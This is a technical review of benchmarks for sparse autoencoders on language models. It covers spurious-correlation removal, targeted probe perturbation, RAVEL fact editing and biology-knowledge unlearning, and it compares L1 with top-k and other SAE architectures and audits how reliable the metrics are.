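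How much a classifier relies on each of the two cues varies with the model. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that classifiers on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, as in the original experiment, while those on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. Because the Gemma classifiers had little gender bias to remove, the researchers reversed the task and ablated profession to improve gender detection. For architects and journalists, the best ablation raised gender accuracy from 0.69 to 0.94 and lowered profession accuracy from 0.80 to 0.55. Training settings also affected how much a classifier relied on each cue. With large batches, the Gemma classifier's gender accuracy was under 55%, barely above chance.

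The reversed task is a fair test of whether an SAE separates two concepts. It is less like removing a bias in practice, because the experimenters choose the "spurious" cue after seeing which cue the classifier relies on more.

### Results in SAEBench

The main results are for SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, with N = 20. L1 SAEs scored lowest, top-k and BatchTopK SAEs scored higher, and Matryoshka SAEs scored highest. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs lead by 30–40% on SCR and absorption, a far larger difference than any they found on sparse probing. This lead holds mainly at L0 values of 40 to 200 and often disappears above 200.

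The gap between L1 and top-k SAEs cannot be credited entirely to the top-k rule, because Gated, JumpReLU and P-annealing SAEs also beat the L1 SAEs without using top-k selection. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the plain L1 penalty than for top-k. The Matryoshka SAEs' further lead over BatchTopK must again come from nesting.

Shrinkage may explain part of the L1 SAEs' poor score, because SCR adds the reconstruction error back after the ablation and so restores whatever the L1 penalty had removed. Absorption is another likely cause, since ablating a general gender latent leaves the cue in place wherever a more specific latent has absorbed it. The SCR results don't show how much each cause contributes. One way to find out would be to set L1 latents to suitably negative values instead of zero, which would compensate for shrinkage but not for absorption.

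The Matryoshka SAEs have no such advantage on Pythia-160M, possibly because the smaller model represents professions too weakly. If so, the evidence for the ranking of architectures comes largely from one layer of one model.

SCR scores are best at a moderate L0. Scores on targeted probe perturbation (TPP), a related test of whether ablating one class's latents leaves the other classes unaffected, are best at L0 values above 400.

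### Width and the number of latents ablated

With N fixed, most architectures score lower as width rises from 4k to 65k latents, though Matryoshka SAEs generally improve. Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, which have up to a million latents, also do worse as they get wider, on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. L1 SAEs are a partial exception, since their scores improved between 16k and 65k latents but remained the lowest.

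Feature splitting would explain the general decline, because ablating 20 latents removes less of a concept when it is spread over more latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which keep their general latents, should decline less.

A simpler explanation for the decline is that ablating 20 latents removes a smaller share of a larger SAE. Karvonen and colleagues reject this explanation because the decline also appears at other values of N, from 5 to 500. However, they always compare the two widths at the same N, so the share ablated is four times smaller in the larger SAE. Comparing N = 20 at 16k with N = 80 at 65k would be a better test.

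SAEBench uses N = 20 because a person could still inspect that many latents by hand. The differences between architectures are much the same for N from 5 to 50 but not at N = 500. The stability at lower N matters for the 2024 results because Karvonen and colleagues chose N less neutrally, increasing it until the differences between SAEs became statistically significant.

### Standard and top-k SAEs in the 2024 comparison

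The 2024 paper compares its own standard (L1) and top-k SAEs, trained on 200 million tokens, with JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, with N = 50, the top-k and JumpReLU SAEs clearly outperformed the standard ones. Both did best at an L0 between 20 and 100. The JumpReLU SAEs were trained separately, so only the comparison between standard and top-k SAEs is reasonably fair.

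This version was closer to SHIFT. It ranked latents by their effect on the biased classifier itself, then asked a language model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were unrelated to the desired concept. The judge agreed only moderately with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. But scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench later left the judge out to avoid its cost and possible biases.

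On Pythia-70M, Karvonen and colleagues returned to the nurses and professors and varied which SAEs they used:

| SAEs used for ablation | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Standard, embedding and first five layers | 88% |
| Standard, embedding only | 86% |
| Standard, first five layers only | 84% |
| Standard, fourth and fifth layers | 81% |
| Standard, fourth and fifth layers, residual stream only | 79% |
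| Top-k, fifth layer, residual stream only | 90% |

One top-k SAE did slightly better than 16 standard ones. The fairest comparison is with the two standard SAEs on the residual stream, which reached 79%, 11 points below the top-k SAE. This is the most direct evidence for top-k on the original SHIFT task, but it covers only one pair of professions on a very small model. The top-k figure is also close to the best that any SAE achieved on this pair (91%), so a typical top-k SAE may do worse.

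In the third row, standard latents on the embedding alone reached 86%, nearly as high as all 16 SAEs together. The embedding contains no context, so a latent there can respond only to the token itself. Most of the repair therefore seems to consist of removing words like "she" and "his".

### Deleting the words instead

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, an early 2025 post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, split the 55 latents from the original experiment into the 10 on the embedding and the 45 elsewhere. Ablating the 10 embedding latents gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 84% and 58.5% for ablating the other 45.

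The post then tried a method without SAEs, which deletes pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biased biographies and trains an ordinary linear probe on the remaining text. With activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the probe reached 93.7% on the balanced data and 89.2% on the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining. The same method gave 92.7% with a different model's embeddings averaged over the text, so the task hardly needs a language model.

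The choice of layer makes word deletion look a little better than it is. At layer 4, which the original classifier used, the deletion probe reached 86.5%, lower than SHIFT scored even without retraining. Someone with only biased data might struggle to tell that layer 1 was the better choice, because a probe on either layer would probably score very well on that data. Even so, word deletion takes only a few lines of code and roughly matches SHIFT, which needs 16 SAEs and a person to read 67 latents.

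The post concludes that Bias in Bios is too easy a test, not that SHIFT is a bad method. This also applies to SCR, since half of its class pairs come from the same dataset. The Amazon half is probably harder to solve by deleting words, because a reviewer can express disappointment without using any word from a short list, whereas English marks gender mostly with a handful of pronouns and titles. One commenter on *SHIFT relies on token-level features* suggested comparing word deletion with SHIFT on the Amazon task next.

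The same commenter noted that SHIFT worked as intended, since the ablations removed enough gender information to change what the classifier learned, but that it did not beat a simple baseline. SHIFT may have succeeded here only because it amounted to word deletion, so it might not work on a subtler cue where word deletion would fail. The 84% from the other 45 latents is some evidence that SHIFT did more than delete words, though many of the latents in those layers also detect only gendered pronouns or names. The commenter considered the evidence for SHIFT working more generally "very weak".

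### When nobody has labels for the cue

Word deletion requires someone to know in advance that gender is the problem. SHIFT does not, at least in principle, because the person reading the latents asks only whether each one is relevant to profession, and might notice a cue that nobody suspected. Marks and colleagues had such cases in mind. If the examples of each class come from a different source, a classifier can learn to recognise the source, and there may be no data that pairs a class with another source. They also worry about models trained on human approval when approval and good behaviour always coincide in the training data.

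This is the best remaining argument for using SAEs on this task, but the experiments test it only partly. Marks and colleagues built the gender bias into their data, so they knew what they were likely to find. SAEBench's SCR tests the argument even less, because it chooses latents with a probe trained on labels for the spurious attribute. Anyone with those labels, the class labels and examples of every combination could train the classifier on balanced data and get the oracle's accuracy directly. The 2024 paper does not claim to improve on existing methods of concept removal. A high SCR score is therefore a reason to prefer one SAE to another, but little reason to use an SAE at all.

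SHIFT can also miss a cue, because it can ablate only what the SAE represents in readable latents. The original SAEs failed to reconstruct 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and a classifier could rely on a cue in that remainder that nobody would see by reading the latents.

A convincing test would use a context-dependent cue that the person reading the latents doesn't know about. The Alignment Forum post suggests improving a probe for deception, or finding and removing the features that make a reward model (which scores another model's answers during training) favour flattery. Its author knew of no research that had used SHIFT to separate such concepts.

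## Removing one concept or body of knowledge and leaving the rest

The hard part of removing a concept is leaving related knowledge intact, and three SAEBench tests measure this. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates one class's latents and checks the effect on every class's probe. RAVEL measures how well an SAE can be used to change one fact about a city or a person without changing others. The unlearning test measures how well an SAE can be used to suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. L1 SAEs score below every other architecture on TPP and RAVEL but do about as well as the rest on unlearning. Where researchers have compared SAEs of any type with methods that don't use them, the SAEs have mostly performed worse.

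### Targeted probe perturbation

Karvonen and colleagues introduced TPP in 2024 because SCR needs texts with two labels, one of which can serve as a spurious cue, and few datasets have both. TPP works with any texts sorted into several classes. SAEBench uses five professions from Bias in Bios (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five Amazon product categories. The procedure is as follows:

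1. For each class, train a linear probe to tell its texts from a random mix of the others.
2. Give every latent the attribution score from SCR, and choose the N latents with the highest scores for each class. The sign matters here, so a latent that counts as evidence against "dentist" is not among the dentist latents.
3. Ablate one class's latents, add back the SAE's reconstruction error, and measure the accuracy of all the probes without retraining them.
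4. Repeat for each class and compare the damage to the class's own probe with the damage to the others.

The score is

mean over i of (Aᵢ − Aᵢᵢ) − mean over i ≠ j of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)

where Aⱼ is the accuracy of class j's probe before ablation and Aᵢⱼ is its accuracy after the ablation of class i's latents. Both brackets measure accuracy lost. (The SAEBench paper prints them with the opposite sign, which would give the best SAEs the lowest scores.)

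Suppose ablating the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.70, while the other four probes lose 0.00, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04. The score for this class is the dentist probe's loss of 0.25 minus the others' average loss of 0.02, which is 0.23. If half of the dentist probe's test texts are about dentists, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, so the probe could lose at most about 0.45.

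A low score can mean that the ablation missed most of the concept or that the latents carry several classes at once. For example, a score of 0.09 could come from losses of 0.10 on the target and 0.01 on the others in the first case, or 0.30 and 0.21 in the second. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concluded that TPP is too unreliable for evaluating SAEs, but the paper's measurements give a sense of scale. A Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE scored 0.094 with 50 latents ablated and 0.345 with 500, which suggests that the first 50 covered only a small part of each concept.

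In SAEBench, every other architecture beats the L1 SAE on TPP, and Matryoshka SAEs do best at the usual L0 values. As with SCR, this is stronger evidence against the plain L1 penalty than for the top-k rule. Unlike SCR scores, TPP scores are higher at L0 values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because a low L0 forces an SAE to pack several concepts into each active latent, so ablating the latent harms more than one class.

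The 2024 results give another possible reason. Karvonen and colleagues found that an untrained L1 SAE with random weights did relatively well on TPP when they left out the language model judge. About 9,000 of its latents were active on a typical token, roughly four times the number of dimensions in Gemma-2-2B's activations. This SAE had learned nothing about professions, so TPP scores may rise to some extent just because more latents are active. Higher TPP scores at high L0 are therefore weak evidence that concepts are better separated there.

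The trained SAEs in the 2024 study ranked in the same order as in SAEBench. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, with up to 50 latents ablated, top-k and JumpReLU SAEs clearly outscored the standard (L1) ones. They also approached their final scores faster. The top-k SAEs reached 80% of their final score after a tenth of training, while the L1 SAEs needed almost a third. Stopping at 200 million tokens may have lowered the L1 SAEs' scores, but they also came last in SAEBench, where training lasted two and a half times as long. Scores cannot be compared between the two studies because the 2024 formula uses maxima where SAEBench uses means.

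An obvious baseline for TPP uses no SAE. It subtracts the part of each activation x that lies along the target probe's weight vector w. The probe computes w · x + b, so only the constant b remains and the probe gives the same answer for every text. Its accuracy drops as far as it can, while another class's probe is affected only to the extent that its weights overlap with w. This baseline removes one direction instead of 20 latents and needs the same labels. Karvonen and colleagues cite more thorough erasure methods, including LEACE, which removes a concept so that no linear classifier can recover it, but they don't run them on TPP. SAEBench's charts include PCA, but that baseline is easier to beat because it ignores the class labels.

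### Changing one fact about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) introduced a test that acts on the language model itself instead of on a classifier. For example, a model might complete "Paris is in the country of" with "France". The experimenter also runs it on a sentence about Tokyo, copies the values of some latents from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the model. If those latents encode only the country, the model now places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French".

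The cause score is the share of prompts about the chosen attribute on which the answer changes to Tokyo's. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. The final score is the average of the two. An intervention that does nothing has a cause score of about 0 and an isolation score of about 1. Copying Tokyo's entire activation would ideally give the reverse. Both average about 0.5, so that is the baseline for the final score.

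SAEBench runs the test on cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender), using the entities and prompts that the model answers most accurately. To decide which latents to copy, it trains a mask with one number mᵢ per latent:

new zᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) × (value for Paris) + sᵢ × (value for Tokyo), with sᵢ = σ(mᵢ/T)

The temperature T starts at 1 and falls to 0.0001. A latent with mᵢ = 0.5 starts as a blend with a 62% weight on Tokyo's value, but by the end sᵢ is practically 1 and the latent takes Tokyo's value. A latent with a negative mᵢ ends up with Paris's value. Half of the mask's 7,000 training examples reward changing the chosen attribute, and half reward preserving the others.

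As before, the L1 SAE scores below every other architecture, and Matryoshka SAEs lead at the usual L0 values. Scores are better at a high L0, though the trend is weaker than for TPP. For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised method, multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS), together with a mask. MDAS learns its own directions in the activation space from examples of the changes it should and shouldn't cause, and it scored 0.87. The Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin tested scored 0.706, a little over halfway from 0.5 to the supervised result.

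Small differences in score between SAEs mean little here, because the training seed alone can change the score. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, five SAEs that differed only in their training seed averaged 0.717, with a standard deviation of 0.009.

The supervised method had some advantage because it had more parameters to fit and trained for ten passes over the data instead of two. But the SAE's mask needs the same kind of labelled examples, so the SAE offers little here to make up for its lower score.

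Huang and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap on Meta's Llama2-7B. On entities absent from the training data, an L1 SAE scored 48.6%, MDAS 60.1%, and a mask on single entries of the activation 52.2%. The test was hard for the SAE because it had trained on only 100,000 sentences for each type of entity, and the researchers chose its latents with a linear classifier instead of by their effect on the model. They also found that some pairs of attributes, such as a city's country and its language, are hard to separate with any method, so even a perfect SAE might not reach 1.0 on the Paris example.

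### Top-k and L1 on GPT-2 small

SAEBench gives its RAVEL results by architecture only as charts, but an earlier study has figures for one SAE of each type. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, took 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew and tried to change one without the other. They used OpenAI's top-k SAE and an L1 SAE by Joseph Bloom, and learned a mask for each. The baselines were a mask on "neurons", here the single entries of the residual stream, and distributed alignment search (DAS), the method on which MDAS builds. The scores are percentages:

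| What the mask selects | Layer 1, change country | Layer 1, change continent | Layer 5, change country | Layer 5, change continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| Top-k latents | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| L1 latents | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |

The top-k SAE scores 28 to 30 points higher than the L1 SAE at layer 1 and 6 to 8 points higher at layer 5. Most of this gap probably comes from how well each SAE reconstructs the activation. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 activation with the SAE's reconstruction and swapped nothing, the model still got 95% of the facts right with the top-k SAE, but only about half with the L1 SAE. At layer 5, where the scores are closer, it got 88–90% right with the top-k SAE and 77–86% with the L1 SAE. An L1 SAE that scores 43 on this test does worse than an intervention that changes nothing.

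Different people trained the two SAEs, so they are not a matched pair. At layer 5, about 5% of the top-k SAE's latents were active, compared with 2% of the L1 SAE's, and RAVEL scores tend to rise with L0, the average number of active latents. But at layer 1, where the gap in scores was largest, the two percentages were nearly equal.

The top-k SAE's scores in the seventies also overstate how well it separates country from continent. When the mask targeted the country at layer 1, the country changed as intended 95% of the time, but the continent stayed correct only 51% of the time. Some of that 51% must come from pairs of cities on the same continent, where the continent stays correct even if it is copied from the other city. The neurons scored almost the same, at 96% and 46%, while DAS scored 94% and 93%. The top-k SAE preserved the model's knowledge much better than the L1 SAE did, but it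 separated country from continent hardly any better than the neurons did.

### Unlearning dangerous biology

TPP and RAVEL deal with single attributes, while Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to suppress a whole subject. They used WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. To make sure the model knew the answers, they kept only the questions it answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. This left 172 questions for gemma-2b-it, a small chat model from Google.

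The method looks for latents that fire often on biology papers and rarely on Wikipedia. It discards every latent active on more than, say, 1% of the Wikipedia tokens and ranks the rest by how often they fire on the biology papers. It then sets the top latents to a fixed negative value, which is called clamping, but only on tokens where the latent is active.

Latent 9163 illustrates why removing knowledge requires setting a latent to a negative value. It comes from an SAE that Farrell and colleagues trained in the style of Anthropic's L1 SAEs, and it responds to text about natural selection and adaptation. It is active on the correct answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The model stayed more than 99% confident in that answer when the latent was set to zero, and setting it to −5 made little difference. The model's confidence fell between −10 and −15, and at about −20 it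 was more than 99% confident in a wrong answer. Its performance on unrelated questions didn't drop until the value went below −30.

For the main comparison, Farrell and colleagues used a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope on layer 3 of gemma-2-2b-it, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 59. They did not test a top-k SAE. They compared clamping the SAE's latents with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model's weights to disrupt its activations on the dangerous text while keeping those on ordinary text close to their original values. The two methods suppressed the biology knowledge about equally well. Clamping did more damage to performance on unrelated questions from MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, but less damage to the model's predictions on ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues judged the side effects of clamping to be similar to or larger than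 those of RMU overall, and thought either the SAEs or the intervention would have to improve a lot.

It is also unclear how much the latents' directions contribute. The encoder might just detect biology, after which any large vector would disrupt the model enough to spoil its answers. To test this, they clamped randomly chosen latents instead of the original ones whenever the original ones activated. This worked much worse on gemma-2-2b-it, so the directions mattered there. On gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked just as well. In that case the SAE served only as a detector, and a linear probe trained on the same two corpora could presumably have replaced it.

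Neither method clearly erases anything. Clamping doesn't change the weights, so it protects a model only if users reach it through a company's servers and can't modify it. Farrell and colleagues cite work on RMU by Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai, who recovered much of the lost knowledge by removing a single direction from the activations.

The WMDP-bio questions are a weak measure of knowledge. Of the 172 that gemma-2b-it always got right, it still got 39 right under every ordering of the answer options when the prompt left out the question. The longest option is correct in 42% of the questions. A model can therefore do fairly well using only cues in the options, and a drop in accuracy may partly reflect a lost ability to use those cues.

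### The L1 SAE's unlearning score

SAEBench turns this method into a single score per SAE. It tests 16 combinations of two limits on how often a latent may fire on Wikipedia text, two numbers of latents (10 and 20), and four clamping strengths from −25 to −200. Among the combinations that keep accuracy above 0.99 on MMLU questions about history, geography, computer science and ageing, it reports the one with the lowest accuracy on WMDP-bio. Accuracy starts at 1 because the selected questions are all ones the model originally answers correctly. Suppose one combination lowers WMDP-bio accuracy to 0.55 and MMLU accuracy to 0.97, and another lowers them to 0.70 and 0.995. The first is excluded because its MMLU accuracy is below 0.99, so the reported result is the second, a drop of 0.30 in WMDP-bio accuracy.

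L1 SAEs perform about as well as the other architectures on this test, plausibly because clamping overwrites a latent's value, so any earlier shrinkage from the L1 penalty doesn't matter. An L1 SAE needs only a few latents that fire on biology and rarely elsewhere, and its good results on one-latent probing, at least at a high L0, suggest that it can learn them.

But the test may be too coarse to show a difference. It covers only one subject, because Gemma-2-2B did poorly on most other unlearning datasets. If the MMLU set is as large as the 300 questions that Farrell and colleagues used for their version of this model, a limit of 0.99 allows only two mistakes, so a single question can rule out a combination. The score is also the best of 16 attempts, so luck can raise it. The layer matters a great deal too. Gemma Scope SAEs on the latest layer tested scored close to zero at every width, and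 SAEs on earlier layers did best. Equal scores on layer 12 are therefore only modest evidence that architecture doesn't matter for unlearning.

Later work has mostly changed the intervention instead of comparing architectures. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that a modified clamping rule preserves harmless knowledge better than both RMU and the original clamping. If that holds up, the disadvantage against RMU came from the clamping rule, not the SAE. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses JumpReLU latents to guide fine-tuning instead of clamping them, arguing that clamping distorts activations and leaves the model open to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards).

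*Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) changes the SAE as well. It trains an L1 SAE on the text to be forgotten, the text to be kept and Wikipedia, with an extra objective that compares the latents of different tokens. It also multiplies each latent's value by the length of its direction, so that rescaling a latent can't change its apparent importance. L1 SAEs are evidently still used for this task, but we can't infer from one with such a specialised objective how an ordinary L1 SAE would compare with a top-k SAE.

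### Why the three tests can disagree

Removing a concept by ablation requires finding nearly every latent that carries it, while clamping a single latent can be enough. Suppose a concept has a strength of 3.0 along some direction, three latents contribute 1.0 each, and the model acts on the concept whenever the total is above 1.5. Ablating one latent leaves 2.0, so the model still acts on the concept. Clamping the same latent to −20 brings the total to −18, even though the other two latents are unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues designed SCR and TPP around ablation because it is a stricter test of whether a small group of latents contains the whole concept.

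Clamping is also more likely than ablation to do harm. If the clamped latent's direction overlaps by 0.1 with an unrelated concept, ablation shifts that concept by 0.1 and clamping shifts it by 2.1. The unlearning test limits this harm by choosing latents that rarely fire outside biology. Its score therefore depends much more on when a latent fires than on whether the SAE has split or absorbed the concept. An SAE with a dozen overlapping biology latents could do badly on TPP but well on unlearning.

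RAVEL falls between the two. It can set a latent only to a value that another city produces, so one latent can't overpower the rest as it can under clamping. Its mask may select more than the 20 latents that TPP allows, so it matters less if a concept is split across several latents. RAVEL also leaves out the reconstruction error that TPP adds back, because including it usually lowered the score by about 0.02. Whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct is then missing from the model's activation, and L1 SAEs are weakest at reconstruction.

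## Tests of the benchmarks with repeated runs, known features and random dictionaries

Much of the case for top-k SAEs over L1 SAEs depends on SAEBench scores, and some of those scores are very noisy. In 2026 Chanin audited six of the benchmark's metrics and advised researchers to stop using two of them, SCR and TPP. L1 SAEs had come last on both. The evidence against TPP is strong, but the evidence against SCR is weaker when few latents are ablated, as in SAEBench's main results. A separate study found that trained SAEs and partly random ones had close scores, so even a repeatable metric may not show that an SAE has learned a model's features.

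### How large a difference has to be

The simplest way to check a benchmark is to run it more than once on the same SAE. Chanin ran each metric five times, with different random seeds, on a Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE with 65k latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Any spread in the scores is therefore noise from the test itself.

Let s be the standard deviation of the five scores. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of s√2, because the two variances add. With an exact value for s, 95% of the differences between two equally good SAEs would be smaller than 1.96 × s√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the matching value from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The smallest difference worth believing is therefore

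2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.93s

For one-latent probing, s is 0.009 and the threshold is 0.035. If two SAEs score 0.72 and 0.75, the difference of 0.03 is below the threshold, so a single run of each can't show which is better.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
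| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The 113-dataset test is a later addition to SAEBench that uses many more tasks and tunes the probe's regularisation by cross-validation. Chanin's paper gives no thresholds for N = 20, SAEBench's main setting, so the two N = 20 rows apply the same formula to the standard deviations it reports. SCR does fairly well here, since its threshold is about an eighth of the score. TPP does badly because its threshold at N = 20 is larger than the SAE's score, so another SAE would need to score more than twice as high before a single run of each could show a difference between them.

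These thresholds are only a rule of thumb, because with five runs the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. On a Gemma Scope SAE with 16k latents, the standard deviation for one-latent probing was 0.004, which would lower the threshold to about 0.016. By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs of each SAE reduces the threshold from 3.93s to about 2.3s (the paper gives 1.6s, which doesn't follow from the formula).

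The thresholds may be too strict for comparisons within SAEBench. The formula assumes that the noise in the two scores is independent, but Karvonen and colleagues require every metric to be deterministic, which suggests that all their SAEs are tested on the same sampled texts. An unusually hard sample would then lower every score, and its effect would partly cancel when one score is subtracted from another.

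But the thresholds are too lenient for a claim about architectures, because they leave out variation between training runs. Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested levels each training step used. The training seed accounted for 71% of the variance in one-latent probing scores and the choice of variant for 5%. For SCR at N = 20, the figures were 68% and 15%. L1 and top-k SAEs differ much more than these variants do, so the percentages don't apply to that comparison. But they show that retraining the same SAE with a new seed can change a score more than a modest design change does.

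### Scores that fall as the SAE trains

A sensible measure of an SAE's quality should usually rise during training. To test whether the benchmark scores do, Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at K = 50 and K = 100 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and scored each SAE at 28 checkpoints. Training used 1.5 billion tokens per SAE, three times as many as for the SAEBench SAEs. Reconstruction, both probing tests and RAVEL improved. SCR and TPP at N = 500 fell, so barely trained SAEs scored higher on those two metrics than fully trained ones.

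At N = 20 the results are more mixed. TPP rose slightly for three of the four SAEs after the first 100 million tokens. SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.070 per billion tokens for the two BatchTopK SAEs but rose by 0.008 for the Matryoshka SAE with K = 50. Each BatchTopK decline adds up to about 0.09 or 0.10 over the rest of training, roughly three times the noise threshold.

Chanin treats this decline as a fault in the metric, but at small N it may reflect a real loss in how well the latents cover the concept. If feature splitting and absorption get worse as a BatchTopK SAE trains, 20 latents will cover less of the gender concept at the end of training than they did earlier, and SCR will fall. This explanation would fit the Matryoshka SAE, whose score did not decline, since nesting is meant to prevent splitting and absorption. It fits the results at N = 500 less well, because Matryoshka scores fell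 there too, and 500 latents should be enough to cover a concept that has split into a few dozen.

Either way, an SCR ranking may depend on when training stops. Chanin didn't train an L1 SAE on a real model, so we don't know whether L1 scores would fall the same way or catch up with the top-k scores.

Chanin's figures also suggest that SCR has some use for telling quite different SAEs apart. With N between 2 and 20, the spread in SCR between the four SAEs was 3.5 to 3.9 times the jitter between checkpoints. The ratio was 4.2 for one-latent probing and 14.2 for reconstruction error. The metrics' rankings of these four SAEs agreed moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For the four similar Matryoshka variants, the average was 0.08, or almost no agreement.

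### The metrics on data with known features

A repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, researchers need SAEs whose quality they can calculate directly, which is possible only with artificial data.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on data from *SynthSAEBench*, which builds each activation as a weighted sum of known feature directions. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features form trees in which a feature can be active only when its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAEs had 4,096 latents each and covered seven L0 values from 15 to 45 and five architectures: L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit, which selects its latents one at a time.

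The main measure of true quality is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each latent's direction with a different true feature so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, then averages the pairs' cosine similarities, ignoring sign. If an SAE had three latents with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its MCC would be 0.7. A second measure, F1, checks whether each latent is active at the same times as its feature.

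Chanin then built artificial versions of the benchmark tasks. A probing task might ask whether feature 1,347 is active. For SCR, a pair of known features takes the place of profession and gender. A metric that works should rank the 35 SAEs roughly as MCC or F1 does. The table gives the rank correlations with MCC, where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation:

| Metric | Few latents | More | Most |
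|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 (k = 1) | +0.76 (k = 4) | +0.49 (k = 16) |
| TPP | −0.03 (N = 10) | +0.46 (N = 100) | +0.60 (N = 500) |
| SCR | +0.65 (N = 10) | −0.15 (N = 100) | −0.64 (N = 500) |

TPP fails this test at N = 10, where its correlation with F1 is −0.69. It does better at N = 500, but TPP scores at that setting fall during training on the real model, so no value of N looks reliable. TPP also tracked MCC better on features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn, which Chanin included as a negative control.

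SCR's correlation at N = 10 is almost the same as that of one-latent probing, a metric that Chanin recommends. It stays positive up to N = 20 but falls to −0.31 at N = 50. The negative values may exaggerate the problem for real SAEs, because ablating 500 latents removes 12% of a dictionary with 4,096 latents but less than 1% of one with 65k.

The result at N = 10 is more worrying. Chanin included a perfect dictionary, whose latents had exactly the right directions and activations, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted feature, so most of the ten ablations remove something else. Whatever the cause, a metric that scores a flawed SAE above a perfect one can't reliably rank good SAEs against each other.

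Chanin also repeated the test on three variations of the artificial data, and SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Each variation had only five trained SAEs, so those correlations are very rough. SCR also depends on how the experimenter trains the probe. In a single run that included the perfect dictionary and three deliberately damaged SAEs, raising the batch size from 16 to 64 lowered the correlation from +0.79 to +0.54.

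Sparse probing has a different weakness, which is that a probe can succeed even when the latents' directions don't closely match those of the features. Probes using 16 latents scored above 0.99 on single features for nearly every trained SAE, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The audit applies only indirectly to top-k and L1 SAEs. L1 SAEs appear only in the artificial data, as one of five architectures in a pooled correlation. Chanin calls N = 10 the canonical setting for SCR and TPP, while SAEBench reports its main results at N = 20. Chanin also left out unlearning, which needs a chat model, and absorption, which measures one particular failure, so the audit provides no evidence for or against L1's last place on absorption.

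### L1 against BatchTopK with known features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare the architectures on the same artificial data. Their L1 SAEs follow Anthropic's April 2024 recipe. To match L0, they trained these SAEs with a controller that compares a running average of L0 with the target and adjusts λ after every batch. They trained five SAEs from different seeds at each L0.

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU were close to each other. How L1 compares with BatchTopK depends on the data. With feature trees six levels deep and an L0 of 25, L1 SAEs did poorly on reconstruction, MCC and F1, while BatchTopK ranked in the middle on all three. This agrees with SAEBench, where L1 came last on absorption, another test of hierarchical features.

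The result changes when each feature's strength varies widely between occurrences. The features have average strengths of 4 to 5, and when the experimenters raised the standard deviation towards 10, L1 SAEs had the best MCC of any architecture. The paper does not explain why. F1 fell for every SAE in this setting because a weak occurrence of a feature looks much like interference from other features. The L1 SAEs therefore had the most accurate directions but did not necessarily detect the features well.

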